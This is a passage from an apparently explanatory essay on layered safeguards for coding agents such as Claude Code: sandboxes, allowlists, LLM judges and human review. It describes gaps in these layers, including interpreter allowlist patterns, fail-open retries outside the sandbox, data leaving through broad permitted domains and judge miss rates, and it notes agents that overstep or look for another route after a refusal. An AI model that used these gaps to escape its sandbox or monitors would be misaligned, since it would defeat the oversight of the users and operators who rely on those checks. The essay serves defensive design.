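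- **Copying the operating system's work.** Janus kept its own record of a program's network connections, and the record could become wrong. Experienced programmers wrote this code, and nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Asking the kernel directly solved the problem.
- **Indirect paths.** A program that can't open a file may be able to get it from another program that can.
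- **Races.** Something can change between the check and the action, as it can with a command filter. Janus addressed one form of this by copying a request's details into protected memory before checking them.
- **Incomplete restrictions.** Garfinkel describes three successive rules meant to prevent problems with symbolic links, each stricter than the last. All three left a gap.
- **Side effects of refusal.** Some programs start with administrator rights and ask the kernel to take them away. If the monitor refuses that request and the program doesn't check the answer, it continues with full rights.

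Several of these pitfalls resemble the failures of text filters. Janus could fix some of them because the kernel has the correct information, such as which file a path leads to at that moment, and a command's text doesn't. In 2025, *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues) was still proposing solutions to the pitfalls of intercepting system calls.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to Claude's own file tools or the helper programs that Claude Code starts. To put all of these inside one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole product in a container or virtual machine.

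Text matching also determines which commands run outside the sandbox. Users can list patterns for these commands, for instance when a tool doesn't work inside it. A line runs outside only if every command in it matches and it contains no command substitution or redirect to a file. But if a pattern covers an interpreter, the agent can write a script and run it outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

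Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default in two cases. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and if an allow rule matches the command, it runs without a prompt. Users can change both settings.

### Proper and improper use of a permitted channel

A sandbox limits which files and computers a command can reach, but it does not check whether the command should use them. An agent allowed to write to the project folder can correct a file or ruin it. If it is allowed to contact a code-hosting site, it can publish a fix or upload the company's source code to a stranger's account. The harmful file or network requests may look the same as the legitimate ones.

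Anthropic's network filter, for example, checks the name of the site a command requests but doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that permission for a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. InfoQ (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led the company to revise some of its designs.

A team could reduce the problem by letting the agent reach only an internal server that accepts changes to one repository. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular change is right. That depends on what the user asked for, which neither the command's text nor a system call contains.

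### LLM judges and people as fallbacks

An LLM judge can take the user's request into account. Anthropic's judge in auto mode doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could make a dangerous step look safe. It doesn't receive tool results either, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic included both, the judge did worse on a test of agents that had overstepped. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

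In Anthropic's March 2026 test, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary tool calls and missed 17 percent of real cases of overstepping. The test included only 52 such cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9 to 30 percent. The judge is a useful fallback, but it can't guarantee that overstepping will be caught.

A judge can also check only the actions sent to it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions. Many of these were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without asking the judge. The ambiguity of the tasks partly explains why the figure is much higher than Anthropic's, but the file edits show that a layer's coverage can matter as much as its accuracy.

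The commonly cited figure that people approve 93 percent of prompts comes from Anthropic's March 2026 article on auto mode, which doesn't give the number of prompts or the period covered. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers is better evidence that people miss dangerous commands.

In that experiment, a second check by the same testers would have added little. According to Anthropic, the judge blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked 6 that the judge had allowed. Letting either one block a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

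Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. The difference suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial questions than to hundreds of small ones, though they may also disagree with plans more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is more realistic if a sandbox and a sound allowlist have already dealt with the routine commands.

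### Which layer suits which danger

A denylist is most useful against accidents, which usually involve the ordinary form of a command. Adding a rule that blocks that form or requires approval for it takes little effort. An LLM judge can catch some mistakes that no pattern describes, such as deleting a colleague's files after a vague request to clean up, if it is told whose files the agent may delete. A sandbox limits the damage but doesn't protect the files the agent is supposed to work on, so backups and version control matter too.

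The main protection against planted commands should be a sandbox that contains only the secrets the agent needs and has very few network routes. A low average miss rate offers little reassurance here, because the attacker chooses the wording. Commands that must run outside the sandbox should go through a sound allowlist. An LLM judge makes an attack harder, particularly if it never reads the planted text, and it is one of the few layers that can detect misuse of a permitted route.

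Run-time limits are also needed when an agent looks for another route after a refusal, because a sandbox blocks the same request however the agent rewords the command. The sandbox may still have a flaw, and OpenAI's long-running model found one after an hour of trying. The harness should therefore count refusals, review the whole sequence of actions, and stop the session if the attempts continue. In Claude Code, it also makes sense to turn off the option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, because it gives the agent another route.
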